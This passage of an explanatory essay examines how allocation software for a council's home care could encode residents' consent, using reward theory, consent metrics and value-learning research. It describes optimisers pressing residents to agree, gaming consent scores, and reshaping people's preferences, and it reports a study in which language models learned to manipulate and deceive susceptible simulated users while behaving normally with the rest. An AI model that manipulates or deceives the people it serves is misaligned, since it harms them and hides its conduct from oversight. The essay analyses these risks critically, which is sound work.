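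The council's designer can copy this by penalising only the council's own overrides. The agency's conduct then no longer affects the score, and Ana keeps her hours. But if the council itself expects to override two people next month unless it overrides Ana today, the penalties are again 10 for overriding her and 20 for not doing so. To avoid that, the objective must also be relative to time, penalising only an override in the current decision. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the strategy as letting value vary with both the agent and the time. If the penalty covers only the council's present act and exceeds any possible gain, the objective and the constraint select the same allocation whenever the council knows the facts and some allocation respects every refusal.

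### An infinite penalty

Making the penalty infinite seems to remove the need to guess the largest possible gain. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* recasts an absolute rule against lying as, roughly, an instruction to each person to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. If overriding Ana carried an infinite penalty, no improvement in Ben's welfare could outweigh it, so the change in his health would make no difference.

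An infinite penalty does not by itself deal with the agency. If the objective still counts everybody's overrides, one override and two overrides both score minus infinity, so the options tie and the score does not rule out taking Ana's hours. A designer could instead rank options by the number of overrides and use welfare only to break ties, which is what Dreier means by giving violations a "lexically prior negative weight". But Ana would then lose her hours, because one override is fewer than two. However large the penalty is, the objective has to be relative to the council and to the present decision.

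Uncertainty about consent causes a different problem. Suppose Ana's file records that she agreed, and q is the probability that the record is false. With the original gain of 4 points and a penalty of 10, the expected benefit of moving her hours is 4 − 10q. This is positive whenever q is below 0.4, so the software would act on a record with a 39 per cent chance of being false. A penalty of 400 lowers the limit to 1 per cent, but the limit rises to 2.75 per cent if the gain is 11 points. The software will therefore act on weaker evidence of Ana's consent when other people stand to gain more.

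With an infinite penalty, the limit is zero. Since no record is certain, the software would never move anybody's hours. If leaving the hours alone also carried any risk of wronging someone, every option would score minus infinity and the software would have no basis for choosing. A constraint can avoid both results by fixing the standard of evidence directly. For example, the council could require 99 per cent confidence in the record, whatever the gain.

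### When no single ranking exists

Brown asks which moral theories can be restated as maximising a single ranking. He makes the test easy to pass, requiring only that the verdicts match. Let R_i(A) be the set of outcomes that a theory permits agent i to choose from a finite set of options A. The theory counts as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of outcomes always has R_i(A) as its top-ranked members of A, for every agent and every set of options. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions together:

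- Agent neutrality: R_i(A) = R_j(A), so any two agents facing the same options have the same permissions.
- No moral dilemmas: R_i(A) is never empty.
- Dominance: if x is permitted and y forbidden in one set of options, then y is forbidden in every other set that contains x.

Side constraints are not agent-neutral, because they can require different agents to choose differently between the same two outcomes. If only the council overrides somebody in the first outcome and only the agency does in the second, the council must choose the second and the agency must choose the first. No single ranking can put each outcome above the other.

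Brown considers the reply that the ranking could be relative to the agent. He answers that if one such ranking fits a theory's verdicts, many others fit them equally well, so there is no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. This is a serious objection to a claim about the nature of morality, but it matters less to a council, because its software acts for one agent and needs only one ranking that works. The difficulty would return if the council and the agency ran the same program with the same objective.

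The condition about dilemmas affects the council more directly. Suppose its budget falls from ten hours to nine, and Ana, Ben and Cara all refuse to lose any. A constraint against overriding refusals removes every allocation, and the software reports that nothing is allowed. The penalty version ranks a finite list of allocations, so there is always one at the top. Here it would take an hour from Ana, because she loses the fewest points. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and thinks consequentialism is better for excluding them. Even if he is right, the empty list is useful because it shows officers that they have to choose whose refusal to override. A top-ranked allocation would look like any other week's result.

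A rule can also break dominance by leaving people some latitude. Suppose the council lets residents choose any allocation that scores at least 80 per cent of the best one available. If the available allocations score 100, 80 and 60, residents may choose the one that scores 80. If an allocation that scores 120 replaces the one that scores 60, the threshold rises to 96, and residents may no longer choose the 80, although they may still choose the 100. The numbers come from a theory Brown made up to show the problem.

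These limits are modest, since Brown leaves open the possibility that many familiar theories could be restated. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) denies that they could, arguing that even standard versions of Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics cannot be restated.

### Reward functions

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much numerical reward as possible. In the standard set-up the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on earlier events. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of such a reward. Results from this research apply to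 an allocation system that makes a series of decisions, each affecting the next, as a council does when it reviews hours every week.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples is a program moving on a grid that may go in any direction, provided that it always goes in the same one. A rule of equal treatment has the same structure. Suppose Ana and Ben both refuse a cut, and the council may honour both refusals or override both, but must not treat them differently. Let a_H and a_O be the rewards for honouring and overriding Ana's refusal, and b_H and b_O the rewards for Ben's. If both consistent policies are to be best, each must reach the highest possible total, M:

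a_H + b_H = M and a_O + b_O = M

The four rewards therefore add up to 2M. The two inconsistent policies earn a_H + b_O and a_O + b_H, which use the same four rewards, so their totals also add up to 2M. Since neither total can exceed M, both must equal M. Any Markov reward that makes the consistent policies best therefore makes the inconsistent ones just as good.

The proof depends on the program having no record of how it treated Ana when it reaches Ben. If the designer adds that fact to the state, the reward can penalise a mismatch. Abel and colleagues assume a fixed and finite set of states, deterministic policies, a fixed discount rate (the rate at which later rewards count for less) and a reward that does not depend on history. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some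 of these sets had no suitable reward. Councils rarely choose acceptable policies at random, so these frequencies are of little use for estimating how often real rules would fail, but they show that failures are not confined to specially built examples.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. It treats a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and begins with four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, either one is preferred or the two are equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is preferred. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and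 B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a goal satisfies these four axioms, a utility function u over whole histories represents it. The reward for a new event t after history h can then be the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). A rule about consent can take this form, since the history includes Ana's answer. Bowling and colleagues warn that such a reward may require complete memory of the past, which a program may not have. Storing one answer, though, takes very little memory.

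For a Markov reward, "Settling the Reward Hypothesis" adds a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that placing the same event t at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The event can therefore shrink or remove the difference but cannot reverse it, as consent does. With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 10, moving Ana's hours without her agreement is 6 points worse than leaving them, but if she agrees beforehand, moving them is 4 points better. No factor between 0 and 1 turns −6 into +4, so a reward that depends only on the latest event cannot express even this simplest rule about consent. The designer has to include her answer in what the program observes when it moves the hours.

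An absolute rule, under which no gain can justify any risk of an override, violates the continuity axiom, so no utility function with finite values can represent it. With the penalty of 10, moving Ana's hours is exactly as good as leaving them when there is a 40 per cent chance that her agreement is false. The axiom requires a break-even probability like this, and under an absolute rule none exists.

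If Raz is right that attachments like Ana's to her carer, Marta, are incommensurable with extra minutes of care, completeness excludes them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer who enters a number anyway is deciding how Ana's attachment compares with extra minutes, a question on which she took no position.

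### Limits on overrides, and the ability to withdraw

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right policy best, because a program in a complicated environment will often settle on a policy that is not the best one. This stricter requirement matters because some Markov reward can always make a particular policy best, provided that policy always takes the same action in the same state. But a council that already knows the best policy has little need for software to find it.

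Under the stricter test, they prove that one reward can replace several objectives only if the combined ranking amounts to a weighted sum. Rankings that give one objective absolute priority fail, as do rankings that maximise one objective once another has reached a threshold, except in trivial cases. The max-min rule usually fails too.

A fixed penalty for each override cannot represent a threshold, because it cannot make the ranking of policies change direction at the limit. Suppose the council accepts that mistaken records will lead to some overrides, and sets a limit of 1 per cent of cases. The council wants as much welfare as possible below the limit and fewer overrides above it. Each override gains 11 points. If the penalty is less than 11, the software always ranks policies with more overrides higher, even far beyond 1 per cent. If the penalty is more than 11, it always ranks policies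 with fewer overrides higher, even below 1 per cent. If the penalty is exactly 11, it ranks them equally.

Their results on what they call modal tasks bear more directly on consent. A modal task depends on what a program could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction that a program should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. The right to withdraw consent is similar. Suppose Ana agrees to give up two hours and never changes her mind. She might have been able to get the hours back with a phone call, or the council might have signed them away under a twelve-month contract. Her answers and her hours are the same in both cases, so a complete record of who said what and who received what would not show whether she could have withdrawn. The requirement that she had a reasonable alternative to agreeing also depends on what was possible.

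Skalse and Abate represent a modal task by letting the reward depend on the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. They prove that for any single environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies exactly as the modal one does. But no single ordinary reward can do this in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition function makes no difference to the ranking. A designer could list the states from which Ana can get her hours back and penalise all the others, but the list would be wrong as soon as the council signed a new contract. The penalty of 10 points had a similar weakness because it matched a constraint only until Ben's health changed.

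They think that making such a list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let a program pursue a task in an environment that nobody has described to it. This objection is weaker for a council, which writes many of its own rules about withdrawal and can update the list when it changes them. They also point out that specialised algorithms already handle many tasks of these kinds. Their theorems limit what one Markov reward can express, but a designer can still use constraints, several objectives or a model of what remains possible.

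### What a matching objective establishes

Suppose a designer overcomes these difficulties and writes an objective that agrees with the council's consent rule in every case the council will ever face. This would show that software can follow the rule by maximising something, but not that the rule was really about producing good outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same method turns utilitarianism into a Kantian theory, if one assumes that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure. Dreier would say that theories with identical verdicts are only different notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. On his view, the council loses nothing by restating its rule, but the restatement does not support the idea that consent is a kind of welfare.

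Critics of consequentialising add that it gets the explanation backwards. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong. Earnest consequentialisers such as Portmore reply that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes. The council does not have to resolve that dispute, but its designer will almost certainly follow the order Carritt and Ross describe, adding the penalty to the objective because somebody already thought that overriding Ana was wrong.

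If the designer builds the ranking from the rule's verdicts, the ranking cannot settle a case that the rule left open, such as whether silence counts as refusal. And if the software keeps only the number, a later official cannot tell whether the 10 points were meant to allow an override when the benefit was large enough or to prohibit overrides altogether. When Ben's health changes, an official who thinks overrides were allowed will let the software take Ana's hours, and one who thinks they were prohibited will raise the number.

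When an objective includes Ana's answer, her answer can raise the score. At the original values, a "yes" allows a gain of 4 points. If the software controls how the request is worded or how often she receives it, it can pursue a higher score by finding ways to get her to agree.

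## What happens when consent is scored and the score is optimised?

The only fact about Ana that the council's penalty used was whether she had refused. When a decision affects many people, some will usually agree and others will not, and a council may want a single number for the overall level of consent. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) makes the most explicit attempt to define one. It is a single-author working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Murad Farzulla first posted it in January 2026, and by the August 2026 revision he had given up several of its main claims.

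His axiom is that no commitment should bind people who did not authorise it, with each person's standing weighted by their stake in the outcome. He offers a rule for applying the axiom and two further scores.

### A threshold for consent

To use the rule, an analyst lists the affected set, meaning everyone whose interests the decision touches. Each person i in it has a stake s_i, a number for how much the decision could change things for them, whether for better or worse. Let c_i be 1 if person i has consented and 0 if not. The consenting share q is the part of the total stake that belongs to people who have consented:

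q = Σ s_i c_i / Σ s_i

The decision counts as authorised if q is at least θ (theta), a threshold above 0 and no greater than 1.

Suppose the council sets θ at 0.6 for the move from (4, 3, 3) to (2, 4, 4). Ana refuses, and Ben and Cara agree. One assessor puts the stakes of Ana, Ben and Cara at 5, 3 and 2. A second assessor thinks Ana would cope better and Cara needs the extra hour more, and puts them at 4, 3 and 3. The first assessor then wonders whether to count Ana's daughter, who would have to cover the missing visits. She has a stake of 2 and refuses.

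| Stakes | Stake of those who agree | Total stake | Consenting share | Reaches 0.6? | Unanimous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | No | No |
| 4, 3, 3 | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 5, 3, 2, and 2 for the daughter | 5 | 12 | 0.42 | No | No |

Ana, Ben and Cara give the same answers in every row. The move passes or fails the 0.6 threshold depending on how much an assessor thinks two hours of care are worth to Ana and whether daughters count as affected. Farzulla recommends calculating the share for every plausible set of stakes and every plausible set of affected people, then reporting the range. Here the range is 0.42 to 0.60, so the council would have to report that the result depends on choices it has not settled, and it could not use the range to settle them.

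If θ is 1, everyone with any stake has a veto, so the sizes of the stakes don't matter and the move fails in all three cases. Farzulla holds that only this version expresses the axiom. A council may have good reasons to use a lower threshold, since one person could otherwise block every change, but it would then bind some people without their authorisation. He thinks the council should say this openly and not describe majority rule as a kind of consent.

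### Voice and friction

Farzulla's second score, effective voice, replaces the yes or no with v_i, a number from 0 to 1 for how much influence person i has on the result:

L = Σ s_i v_i / Σ s_i

An analyst could estimate v_i by asking how often the result would change if person i had answered differently and everyone else had answered the same. Suppose this gives 0.4 for Ana and 0.9 each for Ben and Cara. If their stakes are 5, 3 and 2, L is 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.6 even though Ana has refused and the consenting share is only 0.5. Farzulla therefore says that analysts should report L as influence, not as consent.

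The third score is a friction index, which he designed to predict how much trouble a decision will cause, such as deadlock, delay or refusal to cooperate:

F = σ(1 + ε)/(1 + α)

- σ (sigma) is the total stake, divided by a fixed reference amount so that it has no unit.
- ε (epsilon) is the share of the uncertainty about people's preferences that remains after the decision-maker has heard from them. It runs from 0 to 1.
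- α (alpha) is alignment, the correlation between what people want and what the decision-maker pursues, over a stated range of situations. It is 1 when the two always rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated, and close to −1 when they are opposed.

If σ is 10 and both ε and α are 0.5, F is 10 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 10. If α drops to −0.5, F rises to 30, and it grows without limit as α approaches −1. With perfect information (ε = 0) and perfect alignment (α = 1), F is still 5. Farzulla chose the formula for this behaviour and, as the August version makes clear, did not derive it from the axiom.

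The formula does not include Ana's answer, so F would be low if the council guessed everyone's wishes correctly without asking anybody. Averaging α can also hide her opposition. Suppose ε is 0, and α is −0.8 for Ana and 1 for Ben and Cara. With stakes of 5, 3 and 2 respectively, the stake-weighted average of α is 0.1, which gives an F of about 9.1. Calculating F for each person and adding the results gives 27.5, of which 25 comes from Ana.

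### Tests with learning programs

Farzulla tested the friction index on computer programs instead of people. In the February 2026 version, he describes four learning programs that raise and lower a set of resource levels, each trying to bring the levels close to its own targets. He varied three settings that were supposed to stand for alignment, stakes and poor information. Each setting had five values, and he ran all 125 combinations 30 times each, for 3,750 runs. He measured friction by how far the programs' rewards fell short.

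The index explained 10.8 per cent of the variation in this shortfall across the combinations. He had set 70 per cent as the threshold for success before running the test. A simpler model, which gave each of the three settings its own weight and added them up, explained 75.3 per cent. It had four adjustable parameters and the index had two, but it still scored much better on a standard comparison that penalises extra parameters.

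In February he thought he could see why. Programs with unrelated targets seemed to do worst, while programs with opposed targets did about as well as those with similar ones, so he proposed replacing 1 + α in the formula with 1 + α². He withdrew this proposal in the August revision because the procedure meant to generate opposed targets had ignored the minus sign. Two of his five settings, −0.4 and −0.8, were impossible for four programs anyway. If A opposes B and B opposes C, then A and C tend to agree, and the lowest correlation that four programs can all have with one another is −1/3.

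The stakes setting multiplied the rewards, so doubling it doubled the shortfall even if the programs behaved the same way. That could make stakes appear to matter most, as they had in February.

Farzulla repaired these faults and tested again, but the index still performed worse than the model with separate effects. The formula also implies that poor information does less harm when goals are aligned, but the repaired tests suggested the opposite. The tests still supported a narrower finding, that programs with similar targets do better when they all act on the same shared resource. He designed most of the repairs after seeing the faults, so even this finding needs independent replication. None of the programs consented to anything, so the tests provide no evidence about the threshold rule.

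Farzulla also narrowed his claims about politics. In the January abstract, he called arrangements that respect consent "dynamical attractors rather than normative ideals", meaning that systems tend to end up with them because arrangements with less friction last longer. He also said that the same equations govern cryptocurrency communities and political systems. He drops both claims in the August version. He keeps a model in which an arrangement's survival depends on L/(1 + F), but now describes that as an assumption and points out that a coercive arrangement can last because nobody is able to leave it. He also says it would be premature to choose allocations by minimising F.

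### Raising the share without winning consent

The friction index failed as a prediction. The consenting share q makes no prediction, so those tests do not count against it, but it can be gamed when software acts on it. A designer can make q a term in the objective, so that a higher share scores more points, or make q ≥ θ a constraint, so that the 4-point gain from (2, 4, 4) is available only once the share reaches 0.6. In both cases the software can score higher if q rises, and there are several ways to raise q without persuading anyone that the move is right.

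One way to raise the score is to narrow the affected set. Leaving out Ana's daughter raises the share from 0.42 to 0.5. If the council counts only people who return a form, and Ana is too ill that week to return hers, the share is 1. The move then passes even under unanimity, which prevents disputes about the size of people's stakes but not about who has one. Farzulla says that analysts should define the affected set in advance, based on who stands to gain or lose rather than who has complained. A companion paper, *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), adds that counting only formal voters can make exclusion look like missing data, while counting everyone remotely affected can make stakes impossible to estimate. The council therefore has to limit who counts, and wherever it sets that limit, the software or the officials who configure it could change it to raise the score.

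Widening the set of people counted as affected can raise the share just as well. Suppose the council decides that local taxpayers are affected too, with a stake of 0.1 each. If 25 of them agree, they add 2.5 to both the consenting stake and the total, so the share becomes 7.5/12.5, or 0.6. Weighting by stakes is supposed to stop a large group with little to lose from outvoting a small group with a lot to lose, but it only raises the number of people needed to do so. If Ana has a right that the council may not trade away, the council has to protect it with a separate constraint before calculating the share, as Farzulla acknowledges.

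People can also exaggerate their stakes. If Ben reports 6 instead of 3, the share rises to 8/13, or 0.62. Farzulla suggests checking stakes against independent evidence or capping them, and leaves the problem of getting honest reports to economists who study incentives.

The software can also exploit the way the council counts silence. If Ana does not reply, the council can treat her silence as a refusal, which makes the share 0.5, or as consent, which makes it 1. Under the second rule, a reply from Ana can only lower the score. A program that chooses when and how to contact people would then do better by sending her request to an old address or while she is in hospital. Farzulla advises reporting the share under both assumptions and keeping the absence of an objection separate from a recorded yes.

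The software can also get a real yes by making refusal worse for the person. If the council tells Ana that anyone who refuses will go into a reassessment that usually ends with one hour, she will probably sign for two. As Farzulla says, someone who picks the less harmful of two imposed options may authorise that choice without authorising whoever removed the others. But c_i is 1 either way, and the share rises to 1.

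### Pressing Ana to agree

Persuasion raises the share too. Suppose Ana will refuse if the council simply asks her. Three phone calls and a visit would change her mind, at a cost of 1 point in staff time. With the 10-point penalty for overriding a refusal, the software has these options:

- Leave her hours alone, for a gain of 0.
- Move the hours despite her refusal, for 4 − 10 = −6.
- Press her until she agrees and then move them, for 4 − 1 = 3.

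The software will press Ana to agree. Pressing her would still be worth 3 points if the council raised the penalty to 1,000. A constraint does not prevent this either, because (2, 4, 4) is back on the list once she agrees. Even if she has a decision right, the software gains 4 points if she says yes and nothing if she says no.

The incentive also exists when Ana might have agreed anyway. If she would say yes to a plain request with probability p, asking once scores 4p on average, and pressing her scores higher whenever p is below 0.75. The software would therefore press many residents who would probably have agreed to a plain request.

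A designer could subtract points for pressure, but would then have to measure it. A caller who tells Ana that Ben has just come home from hospital is giving her a good reason to agree, while one who hints that difficult residents lose their carers is threatening her. The two calls take the same time and may produce the same answer, so neither measure distinguishes them. It would be simpler to take the asking away from the software and give it to someone whose budget doesn't depend on Ana's answer, with the wording and number of requests fixed in advance.

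### Wanting less

So far, Ana's answer has changed while her wishes have stayed the same. But wishes can change too, as when someone comes to want what limited or unjust circumstances allow. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences and disagree about whether consent based on them counts.

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes someone whose family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. She now sincerely prefers that other people have what they want, and she offers a visitor an ornament from her shelf. Pettigrew thinks it is still somewhat wrong for the visitor to take it, though less wrong than if she had offered it under threat or not at all. Generosity is not objectionable, and the preference is really hers, so the problem has to lie in how she came to have it.

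Outside influence shapes nearly everything people want, so it can't be the problem by itself. Pettigrew argues that some of the ways unjust pressure produces preferences leave a person more room to make up her own mind than others. His main example is Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because of pressure from a partner and from society. Spending time with the child changes how Holt sees being a parent, and Holt comes to value it. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from close attention to being a parent.

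Suppose Ana comes to want two hours of care instead of four. She might have learned that residents who ask for little get treated better, and stopped wanting more so that she would never ask for it. She might have read years of council leaflets suggesting that needing help is a failure. Or she might have discovered, when the council cut her visits for a month without asking her, that she likes getting herself up in the morning. On Pettigrew's account, her agreement is weaker in the first two cases than in the third.

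The third case does not justify the council running such trials. Holt's later preference supports consent to the second child, but Pettigrew does not say that it excuses the pressure to have the first. Similarly, Ana's new preference could support her agreement to keep the shorter hours, but the council would still have cut her visits for a month without her consent. Pettigrew's argument rests on judgements about a few cases, and a reader who thinks that Holt's partner should not benefit from the pressure may disagree about when such preferences support consent.

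If Pettigrew is even roughly right, the council would need to know how Ana formed her preference. A record of her answers doesn't contain that, and she may not know herself. There is also no obvious number for consent that is only partly effective. If a designer sets c_i at 0.5 for Ana, and Ben and Cara agree fully, the share is 0.75 and the move passes, even though Ana loses most and her consent is only half effective.

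### Systems that change what people want

A score based on preferences can improve because the council gives people more of what they want, or because they come to want what the council gives them. Another of Murad Farzulla's working papers, *Consent-Theoretic Framework for Quantifying Legitimacy* (2026), measures friction as the distance between outcomes and people's preferences, weighted by their stakes. He ran a simulation 1,000 times in which people adjusted their preferences after seeing the outcomes. Under the decision procedure that did best, friction fell from 30.3 to 1.5. He says the assumption that people adjust their preferences makes friction fall by construction, and he uses the simulation to compare procedures, not to show that friction will fall. A council that saw complaints about home care fall by 95 per cent could not tell from the complaints alone whether it was giving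 people more of what they wanted or they had come to want what it gave them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the incentive this creates. In most models of a learning program, what the person wants is fixed, but in this one the program's actions can change it. The designer therefore has to decide whether to score the results by what the person wanted before or what she wants afterwards.

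Suppose that an hour of care, now worth 1 point to Ana, would be worth 0.2 points to her after a year of leaflets about independence. Losing two hours would then be a loss of 2 points by her present values and 0.4 by her later ones. If the software scores the move by her later values, the gain rises from 4 to 5.6, so the leaflets add 1.6 points to the score. Scoring by her present values removes the incentive to send the leaflets, but it also ignores any good reason she may later have for changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which values to score by and found that each either left some incentive to influence people in ways they would not want or made the program too cautious.

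In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest. Simulated users can't show how often this would happen to real people. But if a council's software manipulated 2 per cent of residents in this way, a check on 20 randomly chosen residents would have about a two-in-three chance of missing all of them.

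### Using the score for audit

Consent is still worth measuring. The weaknesses come from letting a system, or the people who run it, gain from a higher score. If an auditor waits until after the decision to calculate the share of residents who agreed, uses records that the council cannot edit, and never feeds the result to the software, the software cannot optimise for it. Even a rough measure can then be useful. If 98 per cent of residents in one district agree to cuts and 70 per cent do elsewhere, the auditor cannot tell from the figures whether that district's staff explain the changes better or press people harder. But the auditor can use the figures to decide where to telephone a sample of residents and ask whether they knew they could refuse, and what they thought would happen if they did.

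The measure stops being useful for audit once somebody's interests depend on it. If next year's grant goes only to districts with a share above 0.6, officials will have the same incentive to press Ana as the software did. The auditor also has to control the inputs, because a council that decides who counts as affected can get a good result without altering the records.

An auditor should trust refusals more than agreements, because a council that wants agreement has many ways to produce false agreements and no reason to produce false refusals. A low share of people agreeing is therefore fairly good evidence that consent was missing, while a high share only shows that nothing has gone visibly wrong.

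Farzulla now recommends reporting each measurement separately and keeping a register of who authorised each stage of a decision. He distinguishes failures that a single score would merge. If Ana refused, the decision did not meet the rule. If the council lost her form, nobody knows whether the decision met it. If she gave up two hours for the winter and the council kept them in the spring, her consent was real but did not cover the spring. The council should return her hours in the first and third cases and ask her again in the second.

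Some findings do not depend on the disputed inputs. Ana had a stake under both assessors' figures, and she refused. An auditor can therefore report that not everyone affected consented to the move to (2, 4, 4), and does not need to decide what two hours of care are worth to Ana or whether her daughter counts.

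## Can a system learn what its stated objective leaves out?

An auditor discovers that Ana refused only after the council has moved her hours. Many AI researchers hope to avoid this through value learning, building systems that find out what people care about before acting. Such a system might learn that Ana hates it when officials overrule her, or that she is attached to Marta, without anyone writing either fact into the objective.

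### What happens to whatever nobody listed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about several features of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every feature, but resources are scarce, so beyond some point nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. The machine changes the world step by step to raise its objective. They prove that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective.

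Suppose a carer has 100 minutes a day to divide between conversation and physical tasks such as washing and dressing. The value of each to residents is the square root of the minutes spent on it, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. The council's objective counts only the physical tasks, because carers log those.

| Minutes on tasks | Minutes of conversation | Objective | True value |
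|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moving time from conversation to tasks raises the score, and it also helps residents until the split is even. A council that reviewed the software at that point would probably be pleased with it. After that, each further shift towards tasks raises the score but does residents more harm than good. By the end, the score has more than doubled, but residents are worse off than they were at the start.

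The loss stops there because conversation cannot fall below zero minutes. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is that, for every level of utility u, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u (formally, the possible states at least as good as u form a compact set). Diminishing returns can be enough to meet this condition. Then, for any given u, if the lowest level of some omitted feature is low enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings true utility down to u or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a platform whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but can put only two of them in the objective. Whichever two they choose, optimisation eventually leaves them worse off than at the start.

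A council that shares out ten hours a week will not push anything to infinity, so the theorem is more useful as a warning about the direction of change than as a forecast. It applies to consent in one respect, because asking people takes staff time that could go into visits. An objective that counts only visits therefore favours schedules with no time for asking. The council could add "changes discussed beforehand" to the list of features, but it would then be trading discussions against visits at some rate. The model treats everything of value as a quantity, so it cannot represent a right to refuse.

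Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is a constraint that holds every unlisted feature fixed while the machine improves the listed ones. This removes the problem, but somebody has to protect many things that nobody has named. The second is repeated correction, in which a person checks the results at regular intervals and either rewrites the objective or switches the machine off. The person should list whichever features give the most value per unit of resource at that moment. With 20 minutes on tasks, another minute of tasks is worth twice as much as another minute of conversation, so counting tasks is right for now. At 50 minutes the two are worth the same, and the official should stop.

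The guarantee of improvement holds only if the machine never sacrifices an omitted feature without using the resources this frees, makes changes slowly compared with how often the person checks, and does not hinder corrections. Without the first condition, the safest instruction is to switch the machine off immediately. The model also includes only one person, so an official who corrects the software must already know what residents value, and Ana herself cannot act. The paper leaves combining several people's preferences to future work.

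### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied the same difficulty in employment. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that objectives for machines are incomplete for similar reasons, so a wrong objective is routine and largely unavoidable rather than a sign of careless engineering. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

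The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, the employer can do better by weakening the reward for the measurable ones. A teacher on a fixed salary has less reason to drill pupils for tests than one whose pay depends on their scores. By the same reasoning, the council might protect conversation better by reducing the weight on logged minutes than by inventing a bad measure of conversation.

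The economists also ask who decides when the contract doesn't cover a situation, which is close to the question of decision rights. In the models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, control over an asset should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on joint profit. Darwall would call this the wrong kind of reason because it is based on results. If the software's choices affected the total more than Ana's did, this reasoning would favour giving the software control of her hours.

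Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority is more useful to the council. Formal authority is the right to put one's choice into effect, and real authority is the ability to do so. An official who must approve every reallocation but sees only the proposal and its score has formal authority but little real authority.

### Assistance games

A designer can make a machine's uncertainty about its objective part of the problem it solves, whereas repeated correction treats the objective as settled until someone changes it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) set out the standard version, which researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these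 probabilities as it observes what the human does. Learning what the reward depends on helps the machine earn more of it, so the designer doesn't have to program learning as a separate goal.

For years, researchers could solve only tiny versions of this problem, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build a house in the game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player wanted. A simulated player working alone completed 71 per cent of the house in 200 actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 80 per cent and the player needed 158 actions. Human players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player removed a single block, it removed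 the rest of the extra height.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. On average, the human and the assistant eventually earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

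The guarantee depends on conditions that a council could not meet. The human has to follow a prescribed learning method too. The assistant has to see the true reward after every round, so the council would need a trustworthy measure of how good each week's allocation had been, which is close to what it already lacked. What the human wants may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases like Ana's, where the leaflets led her to want less.

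### Asking before moving the hours

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known assistance game, examines whether a machine will let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's answer, or switch itself off.

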